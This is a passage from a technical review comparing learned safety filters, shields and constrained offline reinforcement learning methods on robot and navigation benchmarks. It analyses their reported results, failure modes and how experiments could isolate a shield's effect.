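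The Hopper average is misleading. About 90 per cent of the improvement with the CCBF comes from BCQ-Lag, which is still over the limit even with the filter. The other four policies were already under the limit without a filter, so the CCBF didn't bring any policy under it.

BC-Safe meets the limit on both tasks without a filter, and its rewards are among the highest in the experiment, at 0.43 on Swimmer and 0.57 on Hopper. Replacing BC with BC-Safe cut the cost on Swimmer by 95 per cent, while adding the CCBF to BC cut it by 58 per cent. If the dataset contains enough safe runs, imitating only those runs may therefore reduce cost more than adding a filter.

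A policy that imitates safe data can still break safety limits. BC-Safe exceeded the speed limit for an average of two or three steps per Swimmer episode, which the benchmark allows. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) describes a stricter test in robot manipulation, where the position limits were the smallest and largest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration obeyed them. The policy π0.5, fine-tuned on these demonstrations, stayed within the limits in 84 per cent of steps when lifting a pot and in only 20 per cent when placing a shoe.

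Tuning may also have raised the CCBF's scores. For Swimmer and Hopper, Tabbara and Sibai report results with the best settings for each of the three barriers and the best checkpoint from training. They don't explain how they chose these, so they may have used the simulator, as Liu and colleagues did for the benchmark. Tabbara and Sibai tuned the iDBF's density threshold in a similar way, but the plain barrier lacks the two settings of the conservative term, so it had fewer chances to benefit from tuning.

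### Two navigation tasks

In the other two tasks, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot receives its position in one task and only camera images in the other. The "steering rule" in the table is a simple controller that steers the robot toward the goal. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed by the percentage with at least one collision.

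| Reached goal / collided (%) | No filter | Plain neural barrier | CCBF | iDBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known position:** steering rule | not reported | 92 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| BC | 96 / 22 | 95 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 10 / 3 |
| BC-Safe | 94 / 6 | 94 / 0 | 93 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| **Camera images:** steering rule | not reported | 34 / 20 | 58 / 4 | 94 / 80 |
| BC | 98 / 36 | 68 / 6 | 86 / 0 | 96 / 14 |
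| BC-Safe | 92 / 22 | 78 / 16 | 94 / 0 | 98 / 10 |

When the position was known, the plain barrier worked as well as the CCBF, and neither had a collision in 500 runs per policy. With images, the CCBF was clearly better and had no collisions when correcting either imitation policy, although with only 50 runs per policy the true collision rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

The success rates understate the benefit of the CCBF, because a run that hits the obstacle can still count as a success. With images and no filter, BC reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs and collided in 36 per cent, so at most 64 per cent of runs reached the goal without a collision. With the CCBF, 86 per cent did. The filter therefore lowered the success rate by 12 points but raised the rate of collision-free success by at least 22 points.

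The published averages for these tasks aren't comparable across columns, because the unfiltered average covers two nominal policies and the others cover three. Including the steering rule makes the filters look worse.

The result with images also depended on a detail of the training code. Tabbara and Sibai normally treat the barrier's value at the next state as a fixed number when they compute the conservative term. When they let training also adjust that value through this term, the collision rate with the CCBF rose from 0 to 34 per cent for BC and to 24 per cent for BC-Safe, about the same as without a filter.

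### Value-guided barriers on a vehicle, a boat and five robots

Tayal and colleagues tested their barrier on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. They ran every method for 500 episodes with five random seeds. All the filters used behavior cloning (BC) as the nominal policy, which is the policy a filter corrects.

| Method | Safe episodes | Episode reward |
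|---|---|---|
| BC, no filter | 48.9% | 20 |
| BEAR-Lag | 65.1% | 14 |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% | 15 |
| BC + plain neural barrier | 92.5% | 45 |
| BC + iDBF | 92.9% | 48 |
| BC + CCBF | 93.6% | 50 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52 |
| BC + V-OCBF | 98.3% | 55 |
| BC + V-OCBF, true dynamics | 99.5% | 56 |

FISOR trains the policy to stay in the region it estimates to be safe, rather than filtering actions at run time. V-OCBF fails much less often than the CCBF, in 1.7 per cent of episodes compared with 6.4 per cent.

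The weak baseline explains much of the gap between filtered and unfiltered policies. Tayal and colleagues generated the dataset with random steering, and BC learned to imitate it. The reward used to measure performance also depends on safety. It grows as the vehicle gets closer to the goal, but the vehicle stops collecting it after a collision, so any method that prevents collisions tends to earn more.

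Replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones reduced the filter's failures from 1.7 to 0.5 per cent of episodes, so errors in the dynamics model account for about 70 per cent of the remaining failures. Safety declined gradually as the model became less accurate. The share of safe episodes was 97.0 per cent with a model trained for half the usual number of steps and 96.3 per cent with one trained for a quarter. Using the learned dynamics to train the barrier as well reduced the share to 94.6 per cent. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to predictions for actions outside the dataset, and the iDBF and CCBF both rely on such predictions during training.

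They also added random noise to the filter's actions and found almost no effect on any of the four filters, even when the noise reached 20 per cent of the action range. They present this as a test of robustness to errors in the dynamics model, but random noise largely cancels out over many steps, while a faulty model can cause errors in the same direction at every step.

The paper is inconsistent about τ. It gives τ as 0.9 for the main experiments, but the 98.3 per cent in the main results matches the result for 0.99, and 0.9 gives 97.7. The difference hardly affects the ranking. Even τ = 0.5, which amounts to ordinary averaging, gives 96.5 per cent, so most of the advantage over the CCBF seems to come from the recursion and the known safety margin rather than the uneven penalty.

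In a second test, a boat has to avoid two obstacles in a river. The current near both obstacles is stronger than the boat's engine, so the boat can't stop in front of them and has to steer away early. V-OCBF was safe in 97.6 per cent of episodes, the plain neural barrier in 88.4 and COptiDICE in 87.9. The comparison doesn't include the two closest competing methods, the CCBF and the iDBF.

The Safety-Gymnasium experiments cover five speed-limit tasks, Hopper, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah, Walker2D and Ant, with 500 starting states for each. Tayal and colleagues report that V-OCBF had the fewest violations on all five, but they show the rivals' results only in a plot. For three tasks they give figures for their own method:

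| τ | Ant: reward, cost | Half-Cheetah: reward, cost | Hopper: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 565, 0 | 100, 0 | 97, 0 |
| 0.9 | 792, 0 | 680, 0 | 770, 0 |
| 0.99 | 735, 0.02 | 583, 0.05 | 527, 0.27 |

τ matters much more here than it did for the vehicle. Averaging makes the barrier so cautious that Hopper earns an eighth of the reward it earns at τ = 0.9, while τ = 0.99 leads to violations on all three tasks. An offline user would have to choose τ without seeing these results.

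The rewards are not normalised, so they can't be compared with those of Tabbara and Sibai. Tayal and colleagues also use only BC as the nominal policy and don't report BC-Safe, with or without a filter. Their experiments therefore don't show whether V-OCBF improves on a policy that simply imitates the safe runs.

### How a filter can make a policy less safe

In the Swimmer and Hopper experiments, the iDBF raised the cost in eight of the ten combinations of task and policy, and the plain neural barrier raised it in four. The worst case was COptiDICE on Swimmer, which exceeded the speed limit in about 33 steps per episode without a filter and about 235 with the iDBF. Its reward also nearly doubled, from 0.30 to 0.57. Since the robot earns reward for moving forward, the filter probably made it swim faster.

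When a learned safety filter corrects a policy, it creates a distribution shift by moving the system away from the recorded states. There, the policy is more likely to need another correction, and the barrier and the dynamics model are less reliable. Tabbara and Sibai note that designers usually deal with this by running the filter, labelling the new data and retraining until the training data matches the states the system visits. Offline, they can't collect that new data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains its barrier on data from a mixture of policies to reduce the mismatch, but warns that the nominal policy may still be unable to finish its task from unfamiliar states.

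Errors in the learned dynamics can also turn a correction into a mistake. If we ignore the limits on actions, the quadratic program has a simple solution:

u = u_nominal + (shortfall / ‖b‖²) · b, where b = g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)

The shortfall is the amount by which the nominal action misses the barrier condition, and b describes how strongly the action affects B. The size of the correction is the shortfall divided by the length of b. For a shortfall of 0.1 and a one-dimensional action with b = 0.5, the correction is 0.2. If the networks underestimate b as 0.05, the correction is 2, the full width of the action range from −1 to 1. The filter then outputs the most extreme action available, which is likely to be rare in the data. If the estimate of b has the wrong sign, the filter pushes the robot towards danger.

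The barrier can also be wrong. On Swimmer and Hopper, Tabbara and Sibai label a state safe whenever the speed is below the limit, even if the robot is accelerating and can no longer avoid exceeding it. This may be one reason why BCQ-Lag stays over the limit even with the CCBF. A barrier B that is negative nearly everywhere causes a different problem. The filter requires B to rise wherever it is negative, so it keeps overriding the policy to follow slopes in B that may be little more than noise in the network.

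Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed on Swimmer. The plain barrier differs from the CCBF mainly in the conservative term, and its average cost was four times as high. This suggests that the plain barrier was inaccurate at unfamiliar states. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that Swimmer has a larger distribution shift than Hopper, where the plain barrier reduced the average cost.

A policy can learn to work with its filter if it trains with the filter switched on. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) fine-tuned controllers for humanoid robots this way, and also gave them information about the nearest constraint and the filter's recent corrections. Compared with further training without the filter, this reduced the time the robots spent violating constraints by 89 per cent and the size of the filter's corrections by more than half. The method trains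 by trial and error, so an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't use it.

### Why the iDBF helped in one paper and hurt in another

In their original experiments, Castañeda and colleagues also tested the filter on two tasks with camera images. A robot in a room with an obstacle spent 46.7 per cent of its time in collision or outside the room without the filter, and 0.3 per cent with it. For a car in a corridor with four corners, the filter reduced the time in collision from 81 to 1.6 per cent. A simpler filter, which allows only actions the BC model considers likely, reached 2.5 per cent in the room and 8.8 per cent in the corridor at its strictest setting, and it changed the actions much more.

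These nominal policies were very poor. The robot headed straight for its goal through the obstacle, and the car drove forward at constant speed without turning. The policies that Tabbara and Sibai used on Swimmer and Hopper had learned from the dataset, and six of the ten combinations were already under the cost limit, so a faulty filter could do more damage.

Tabbara and Sibai blame the labelling. Where recorded runs lie close together, a state labelled unsafe because an unlikely action leads to it often lies on another recorded run, where it is labelled safe, so the network gets conflicting labels for nearly the same state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) explains poor results from this kind of labelling in a low-dimensional task the same way. Camera images from neighbouring runs differ more than positions do,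 which would explain why the iDBF reduced collisions for BC and BC-Safe in the image task but left them stuck in the other task.

Density can't be the whole explanation, because Castañeda and colleagues recorded 5,000 runs in a room ten metres wide. How they collected the runs probably matters as much. Their robot moved at random, and they discarded every run with a collision. In the remaining data, all actions were about equally common in open space, and the only rare ones were those that would have hit something, so an unlikely action was usually a dangerous one. Tabbara and Sibai's navigation data came from a controller heading for a goal. An action can be unlikely in such data just because it leads away from the goal, and labelling its result unsafe trains the filter to block harmless moves. On the vehicle task of Tayal and colleagues, where the recorded steering was again random, the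 iDBF raised the share of safe episodes from 49 to 93 per cent.

The results also depend on the implementation. Tayal and colleagues say the iDBF is too restrictive on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and earns low rewards as a result, while Tabbara and Sibai found higher rewards and higher costs on two of the same tasks. When Tabbara and Sibai gave the iDBF a larger network, its average cost on Hopper ranged from 0.77 to 1.22 across density thresholds, compared with 0.74 without a filter. On Swimmer, the iDBF was still harmful at every threshold they tried.

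### Neither filter is a verified certificate

The theorem behind barrier functions requires the barrier condition to hold at every state in the safe region. Training enforces it only approximately and only at the sampled states. Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is therefore not guaranteed to keep the system near the data. Tabbara and Sibai make no formal safety claim for the CCBF. Tayal and colleagues prove that their recursion keeps the system safe for one step if the barrier and the dynamics are exact, but say that the learned barrier "is not a formally verified certificate".

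Some earlier methods do prove that a learned barrier is valid, by combining dense samples with a bound on how quickly the functions involved can change. If the condition holds with a margin m at a sampled state, and the expression in the condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, then it holds everywhere within m/L of that state. The samples have to be close enough together for these neighbourhoods to cover the whole safe region. Hopper has 11 state variables, so a grid with only ten values for each would contain 100 billion points, whereas the Hopper dataset that Tayal and colleagues used has 1.32 million transitions.

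## Does a shield do better than training the policy to respect a safety limit?

The main alternative to a shield is constrained offline reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself to keep its costs low and then runs it without a separate check. Neither approach is clearly better. On Tabbara and Sibai's two speed-limit tasks, an imitation policy with their filter had lower costs than some constrained policies and higher costs than others. The best constrained methods now keep the average cost within the limit on every DSRL task tried, but they do so partly by using ideas from shields.

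### A limit on the average

The usual objective in constrained learning is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ κ

where R and C are an episode's total reward and total cost, and κ is the cost limit. Most theory discounts both sums.

The objective permits some unsafe events, even serious ones if they are rare enough. Forbidding unsafe states corresponds to κ = 0, because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost.

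A cost limit above zero can still be stricter than a shield. Suppose entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost. Without discounting, the expected cost is then the probability of failure, so a limit of κ = 0.2 caps that probability at 20 per cent. This limit rules out the policy that gambles until it fails, which a shield with θ = 0.2 allows. However, a policy trained on limited data may not meet the limit.

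### Putting a price on cost

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − κ)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy π with λ fixed and adjusting λ, which rises when the policy's cost is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Suppose the only two policies are a fast one with a reward of 100 and a cost of 40, and a careful one with a reward of 60 and no cost. The limit is 20. If λ is below 1, the fast policy scores higher but breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, the careful policy scores higher but uses none of the allowed cost. The penalty λ therefore swings back and forth around 1. The best solution is to choose between the policies by tossing a coin before each episode. This gives an average reward of 80 and an average cost of 20, although half the episodes have a cost of 40, twice the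 limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that its general method converges to a probability distribution over policies like this one.

In offline learning, the algorithm also can't run the policy to see whether it is over the limit, so it has to estimate the cost from the dataset. Errors in that estimate distort λ, the weight on the cost penalty. Chemingui and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or settle on policies that earn almost no reward. Their practical version avoids the estimate by choosing λ from a short list with a bandit algorithm, which learns from feedback what to pick. Two values were enough for strong results, and using more than five improved them little.

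The penalty that a Lagrangian method puts on cost can fail badly to keep a policy within its safety limit. Keswani and colleagues tested BCQ-Lag, a Lagrangian method that many papers use as a baseline, with cost limits of 10 and 5. It met the limit on one of 26 tasks. On the running task Half-Cheetah, its cost was 57 times the limit.

### Asking for a low cost

The constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a sequence model, similar in design to a language model, that learns to predict the next action in recorded runs without an adjustable penalty for cost. Its input includes the recent states and the total reward and cost collected over the rest of the run. At run time, the user enters a high reward and the cost limit as targets, and the program lowers them as rewards and costs arrive.

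CDT is not guaranteed to achieve the reward and cost that the user requests. If no recorded run combined such high reward with such low cost, the request lies outside the training data. When Keswani and colleagues set a cost limit of 10 on the navigation task CarButton2, CDT's average cost was 129. One advantage of CDT is that a single trained model accepts any cost limit.

### Learning where safety is still possible

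FISOR aims for no violations at all in feasible states, meaning those from which some policy could still avoid them. In the version that Keswani and colleagues describe, each state gets a score h(s), which is −1 if the state has no cost and 25 if it has any. The feasibility value V(s) is the highest score the agent will meet from s onwards if it acts as safely as possible, so s is feasible if V(s) ≤ 0. The training target is

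(1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{ h(s), V(s′) }

FISOR learns its value function with the same recursion as the V-OCBF barrier, but with the sign reversed. It uses the learned value to choose the training objective rather than to correct actions. The policy learns to earn reward in feasible states and to keep future violations small in infeasible ones.

The score of 25 determines how much risk counts as feasible. Suppose an action causes a violation with probability p and otherwise leads to a completely safe state. Because training averages over outcomes, the action's value is about 25p − (1 − p), which is below zero if p is less than 1/26. An action with a 3 per cent risk of immediate violation therefore passes as feasible. In effect, the original ban on violations becomes a probabilistic threshold of about 4 per cent, much like a shield's θ.

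The score also limits how far ahead the method looks. With γ = 0.99, a state with an unavoidable violation k steps away has a value of −1 + 26 × 0.99ᵏ. This value is negative when k is more than about 324, so the method counts the state as feasible even though the violation is certain. Episodes of the running tasks last 1,000 steps.

### Spending a budget

Budget-conditioned reachability, the method of Brahmanage and Kumar, allows some cost but restricts actions in much the same way as a shield. Let Q_C(s, a) be the lowest expected future cost after action a in state s, and V_C(s) the lowest from s itself. With a remaining budget of δ, the method allows an action if

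Q_C(s, a) ≤ δ

The budget is difficult to update correctly after each step. Subtracting the costs incurred works when every action has a predictable outcome, but it fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent that can finish safely or gamble with a 10 per cent chance of failure starts with a budget of 0.2, failure has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. A gamble it survives has no cost, so the budget stays at 0.2 and the agent is allowed to keep gambling until it fails.

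Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a different update:

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a)) / γ

Now the budget falls to 0.1 if the first gamble succeeds and to 0 if the second does too, and the agent then has to finish. The safety levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues permit the same two gambles. If the first gamble fails, the budget becomes 1.1, which covers the cost of failing. The average budget after one gamble is 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the update leaves the average unchanged.

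Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the cost values are exact and the limit is achievable, every policy that uses only allowed actions stays within the limit on expected discounted cost. In practice, neural networks estimate these values. During training, the algorithm pairs each recorded action only with random budgets large enough to allow it, but at run time nothing blocks an action for which the budget is too small. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the tendency of offline methods to stay close to their data, and say they needed no extra penalty.

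### Guiding the policy with feasibility

Keswani and colleagues keep FISOR's feasibility values but change how the policy learns from them. FISOR imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp(A/τ), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the alternatives and τ is a constant. If A is too high by 2τ, the weight is more than seven times too large, so a few bad estimates can dominate training.

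FOCAL starts from the recorded action and adjusts it slightly, towards higher estimated reward in feasible states and towards lower estimated violation in infeasible ones. A penalty keeps the result close to the recorded action. Each training example is used to improve either reward or safety, but not both, so the method needs no multiplier λ to balance them.

FOCAL's policy is a network that turns random numbers into actions. Near danger, FOCAL draws these numbers from a narrower range, which keeps the actions closer to typical behaviour. It then checks 16 candidate actions as described earlier and, if they all look unsafe, takes the one with the lowest estimated violation. FOCAL therefore combines a constraint trained into the policy with a learned shield.

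### Results on DSRL

The first table gives the results of Keswani and colleagues at their stricter limits. Each cell shows the average normalised reward, followed by the average normalised cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.49, 7.67 | 0.72, 10.58 | 0.40, 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52, 12.58 | 0.71, 10.63 | 0.59, 7.48 | 1 |
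| CDT | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 | 10 |
| FISOR | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 | 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 | 26 |

FOCAL gets a higher reward than FISOR on 16 tasks and a lower one on nine. The largest gap is on Hopper, where FOCAL scores 0.83 and FISOR scores 0.14. On MetaDrive their rewards are almost the same, but FOCAL's cost is nearly three times as high.

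Aiming for no violations can sacrifice reward that a policy could earn within the safety limit. On the running task AntVelocity, CDT earned a reward of 0.98 with 91 per cent of the permitted cost, while FOCAL earned 0.81 with no cost. Whether CDT did better depends on whether the limit accurately describes acceptable behaviour.

Brahmanage and Kumar used the original, looser limits and averaged the results over all three, so the second table can't be compared with the first. BCRL is their method, and CAPS switches between policies at run time.

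| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (21 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 | 31 of 38 |
| CDT | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 | 21 |
| CAPS | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.86 | 0.38, 0.54 | 34 |
| BCRL | 0.38, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.67 | 0.69, 0.81 | 38 |

BCRL is within the limit everywhere, but outside MetaDrive it earns only slightly more than BC-Safe.

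The MetaDrive result comes from the version of BCRL that subtracts costs directly. With the update for random outcomes, the average reward was only 0.48. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that the two versions are identical when transitions are deterministic and the cost values are exact, so at least one of these conditions must fail in MetaDrive. If the transitions are not deterministic, their theorem does not cover the version that produced the best result.

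The perfect score also depends on tuning. One setting controls how closely the cost estimate approaches the lowest achievable cost. Brahmanage and Kumar tried three values on eight tasks, and no value kept all eight within the limit. Swimmer's cost was 2.19 times the limit at 0.2, and BallRun's was 3.09 times the limit at 0.3. The published scores match a value of 0.3 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 0.2 for the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but somebody with only a dataset would have had no obvious way to know which value to use for which tasks.

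### What a fair comparison needs

To compare a shield with constrained training, researchers should give both the same dataset, safety limit, information about what is unsafe, and tuning effort.

The experiments of Galesloot and colleagues compare shielded with unshielded versions of the same algorithms, so they don't show whether a shield does better than training the policy to respect a safety limit. A constrained learner with the same list of unsafe states might have closed much of the gap between them.

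Tayal and colleagues compared V-OCBF with constrained methods on their vehicle task, where it was safer than FISOR. But V-OCBF used a known safety margin, whereas FISOR normally gets only a yes-or-no cost signal. If they ran FISOR that way, V-OCBF had better information about safety.

Tabbara and Sibai come closest to a like-for-like comparison, on Swimmer and Hopper. Their filters and the constrained policies used the same benchmark data, definition of unsafe and cost limit. But Tabbara and Sibai report the filters at their best settings and checkpoint, which weakens the comparison.

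The choice of checkpoint can matter more than the choice of method. Brahmanage and Kumar reran LSPC, another constrained method, and found that the policy at the end of training exceeded the safety limit on 18 of 38 tasks. When they repeated the comparison but tested policies in the simulator throughout training and kept the best, as LSPC's designers had done, every environment had a safe policy. If only one of the two methods, the shield or the constrained policy, were tuned this way and the other were taken from the end of training, the tuned one would look far better.

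The DSRL comparisons among constrained methods have a milder form of the same problem. Keswani and colleagues gave every method the same data and limits, but they ran the older methods with published settings, many of which the benchmark's designers had tuned for looser limits. They kept FOCAL's settings the same across all tasks, which is stricter than tuning them for each task, but they chose the number of candidates using test results.

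### The case for each approach

An engineer can examine a shield separately from the policy. If the shield is a table of allowed actions, the engineer can look up why it blocks an action in a given state. A constrained policy has no separate safety part to inspect, because the same network weights encode both the task and the safety requirement.

A shield is also easier to update than a constrained policy. If a warehouse closes an aisle, its engineers can add the aisle to the list of unsafe states and recompute the shield, while a constrained policy would need new cost labels and retraining. CDT and BCRL accept a new cost limit without retraining, but not a new definition of which events are unsafe. The same post-shield can also protect many policies, including ones whose training data are no longer available.

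The best argument for constrained training is that the policy can plan around danger. Suppose a short route to a goal earns a reward of 10 and a longer one earns 8, and a shield blocks the last step of the short route. A policy trained without the shield takes the short route, stops at the blocked step, and earns nothing. A policy trained to avoid the danger takes the longer route from the start. This is an argument against adding a shield only at deployment. The algorithms of Galesloot and colleagues remove blocked actions during training, so they can also learn to take the longer route.

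Constrained policies don't need a model of the environment at run time, so they avoid the errors in learned dynamics that can make a barrier filter push in the wrong direction. But they are not always faster. Keswani and colleagues measured run times for 1,000 steps of the Walker2D task and found that FISOR, which refines each action over many passes, took about 18 seconds, while FOCAL took 1.4 seconds. A barrier filter's quadratic programs would take about a second.

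Constrained training can also make a policy overcautious when the data come from careful behaviour. Keswani and colleagues retrained FOCAL on only the 20% of runs with the lowest costs. It had no violations on the three tasks tested, but its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on AntVelocity, while hardly changing on Half-Cheetah.

### Using both

A designer can also put a filter on a constrained policy, as Tabbara and Sibai did with three of their five nominal policies. When they tested these three on Swimmer and Hopper, their conservative filter lowered the cost in five of the six cases, while the iDBF raised it in four. Adding a filter to a constrained policy therefore helps only if the filter is accurate in the states the policy visits.

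FOCAL can be used to test the same idea within one method. With a single candidate action, its run-time check has no effect, because the agent executes that action whether or not it looks safe. Keswani and colleagues ran this single-candidate version on five tasks, and the policy was within the limit on all of them. Increasing the number of candidates to 16 reduced the normalised cost from 0.40 to zero on Hopper and from 0.50 to 0.42 on Walker2D. The other three tasks had no cost either way, but their rewards still rose, because the method also picks the candidate with the highest estimated reward. The test therefore doesn't separate the effect of blocking unsafe actions from the effect of choosing actions with higher estimated reward.

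These five tasks don't include the harder navigation problems. On CarGoal1, checking 16 candidates was not enough by itself. The normalised cost was between 1.36 and 1.63 when Keswani and colleagues drew the random numbers from the same range in every state, and it fell to 0.80 only when they narrowed the range near danger.

CAPS, as Chemingui and colleagues describe it, combines the two approaches by training several policies in advance and switching between them according to the cost budget. The agent can thus change to a more cautious policy, whereas a post-shield would replace a single action. On the ship-navigation task of Brahmanage and Kumar, CAPS was a little safer than BCRL but noticeably less successful. Its close-quarters rate was 0.23, compared with 0.26 for BCRL, and it reached the destination in 73 per cent of episodes, compared with 88 per cent.

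Two layers also protect less if they make the same mistakes. FOCAL uses one network both to train the policy and to check its actions. On three tasks, Keswani and colleagues found that the network had classified the chosen action as feasible in 12.5 to 25.7 per cent of the steps that came before a violation. Some of these actions may have been safe when the agent took them and led to a violation only because of later choices. But where the network was wrong, the same error could distort the policy's training and let the action through at run time.

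## Which experimental designs isolate the effect of the shield?

The simplest test of a shield trains one agent with it and one without. If the shielded agent does better, something about the shield helped, but the two agents differ in at least four ways:

- **Safety knowledge.** Whoever builds the shield supplies information about what is unsafe, which another method might have used just as well.
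- **Fewer actions.** A learning algorithm tends to pick actions whose value it overestimates, and a shorter list gives it fewer chances to do so. If four actions are equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 1.03 too high. With two actions it is 0.56 too high, even if somebody crossed out the other two at random.
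- **A different fallback policy.** SPIBB copies the old policy where data are scarce, and shielding changes the policy that it copies.
- **Protection at two different times.** The shield may change what the agent learns, or it may only correct the agent when it runs.

### Crossing training with deployment

Four arms are enough to separate protection in training from protection in deployment:

| | No shield in deployment | Shield in deployment |
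|---|---|---|
| **No shield in training** | A | B |
| **Shield in training** | C | D |

Each letter stands for a result, such as the average return or the failure rate. B − A measures the effect of adding a run-time shield to a policy trained without one. C − A measures how training with the shield changed the policy itself. A designer who will keep the shield on at run time can use D − B to decide whether to train with it too. D − C measures how much the policy still depends on the shield after training with it.

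The simplest design compares D with A. The difference between them is the sum of C − A and D − C, which can cancel out if one is negative and the other positive.

In an online experiment reported in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained neural network agents to play two-player Snake by trial and error. The reward encouraged an agent to win by cutting off its opponent, which required getting dangerously close. The shield used an exact model of the game and, in its strict version, blocked moves with a collision risk above 0.01. After 270,000 training steps, each policy played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with the strict version.

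| Training | Wins without shield (average reward) | Wins with shield (average reward) |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 (78) | 913 (96) |
| Shield | 698 (39) | 906 (93) |
| Shield, with a penalty for each blocked action | 776 (60) | 919 (98) |
| Looser shield, with the same penalty | 741 (45) | 925 (97) |

The simplest design would have compared 870 wins with 906 and found a small benefit. The full table shows that, without the shield in deployment, training with it led to 172 fewer wins than training without it. With the shield in deployment, the difference was only seven wins, well within chance for 1,000 games. However, the researchers seem to have trained only one policy per setting, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

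Wins are an indirect measure of safety, because a snake can also lose by eating too slowly. Könighofer and colleagues plotted safety violations separately. In most of their experiments, policies trained with a shield had more violations when run without it than policies trained without one. Their explanation is that a shielded agent never carries out a blocked move, so it never receives the penalty for a collision and can mistake the move for a harmless alternative.

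Adding a penalty of −100 for each blocked action recovered only part of the loss. The researchers suspect that this penalty is harder for the agent to learn from because it applies to moves that could lead to a collision later, rather than to the collision itself.

A simpler agent in the same study gave a different result. With the shield on during testing, the version trained with it won 96 of 100 games, and the version trained without it won 54. This agent's only input was the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. The penalties for collisions probably distorted its estimates of the value of eating apples. Whether to train with the shield can therefore depend on what the agent can learn without it.

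### Phasing the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, got a more encouraging result, also with online learning. Their agents learned six grid-based tasks that they could only partly observe. The shield was absolute, and in two of the settings the researchers removed it after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either all at once or by applying it with a gradually falling probability.

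| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

(The paper labels these figures as violations per episode, but an episode can have at most one. They must be totals, apparently over 5,000 episodes and averaged across the six tasks.)

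The agents whose shield was phased out also earned about as much reward as those that kept it. This is compatible with the Snake results because Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning, so whenever the shield was off, an agent could try a dangerous action and receive the penalty. The Snake agents had to act without the shield after learning was over. The Snake experiment therefore tests whether an agent has already learned to do without its shield, while Carr and colleagues' experiment tests whether it can learn to.

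### What should carry over to fixed data

Findings that depend on gathering new experience should not carry over to offline learning. Findings about phasing out a shield are an example, since an offline agent can't try the newly permitted actions.

A shield can also speed up learning by giving the agent better data. In one of Carr and colleagues' mazes, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it found the reward without having learned anything.

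Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield can stop an online agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less cautious. An offline shield avoids this problem because it doesn't influence its data, but it will stay too cautious if it starts out that way.

In offline reinforcement learning, a shield may already have been active while the data were being collected. For the navigation task with known positions in the first version of *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) recorded 2,000 runs of a controller that already had a hand-designed safety filter. Every policy and learned filter in that experiment, including the unfiltered policies, was therefore based on data that a filter had shaped. To measure this effect, researchers would have to add a third factor, whether a shield was active during data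 collection, which doubles the number of arms to eight.

Whether an offline policy becomes dangerous when its shield is removed should depend on how the shield entered training. Suppose the algorithm keeps every record but considers only allowed actions when it looks ahead:

target = r + γ · max over allowed actions a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The network still learns from the recorded outcomes of blocked actions, including their penalties. If the designer deletes those records, the network has to estimate the values of blocked actions without data, and offline algorithms tend to overestimate such values. Removing the shield could then do even more harm than it did in Snake, though nobody appears to have tested this.

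If a policy is trained with a shield and stored as a table that gives blocked actions a probability of zero, keeping the shield on at deployment changes nothing. Galesloot and colleagues measured policies of this kind and policies with no shield at all, but not policies trained without a shield and deployed with one. They could add this comparison without further training by applying the shield to each finished unshielded policy. If these policies did as well as the ones trained with the shield, there would be no need to build the shield into the learning algorithm.

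In Snake, B and D were about equal, but that shield used an exact model. A shield learned from data can be wrong in the states its own corrections lead to, so B and D are much less likely to be about equal when the shield is learned.

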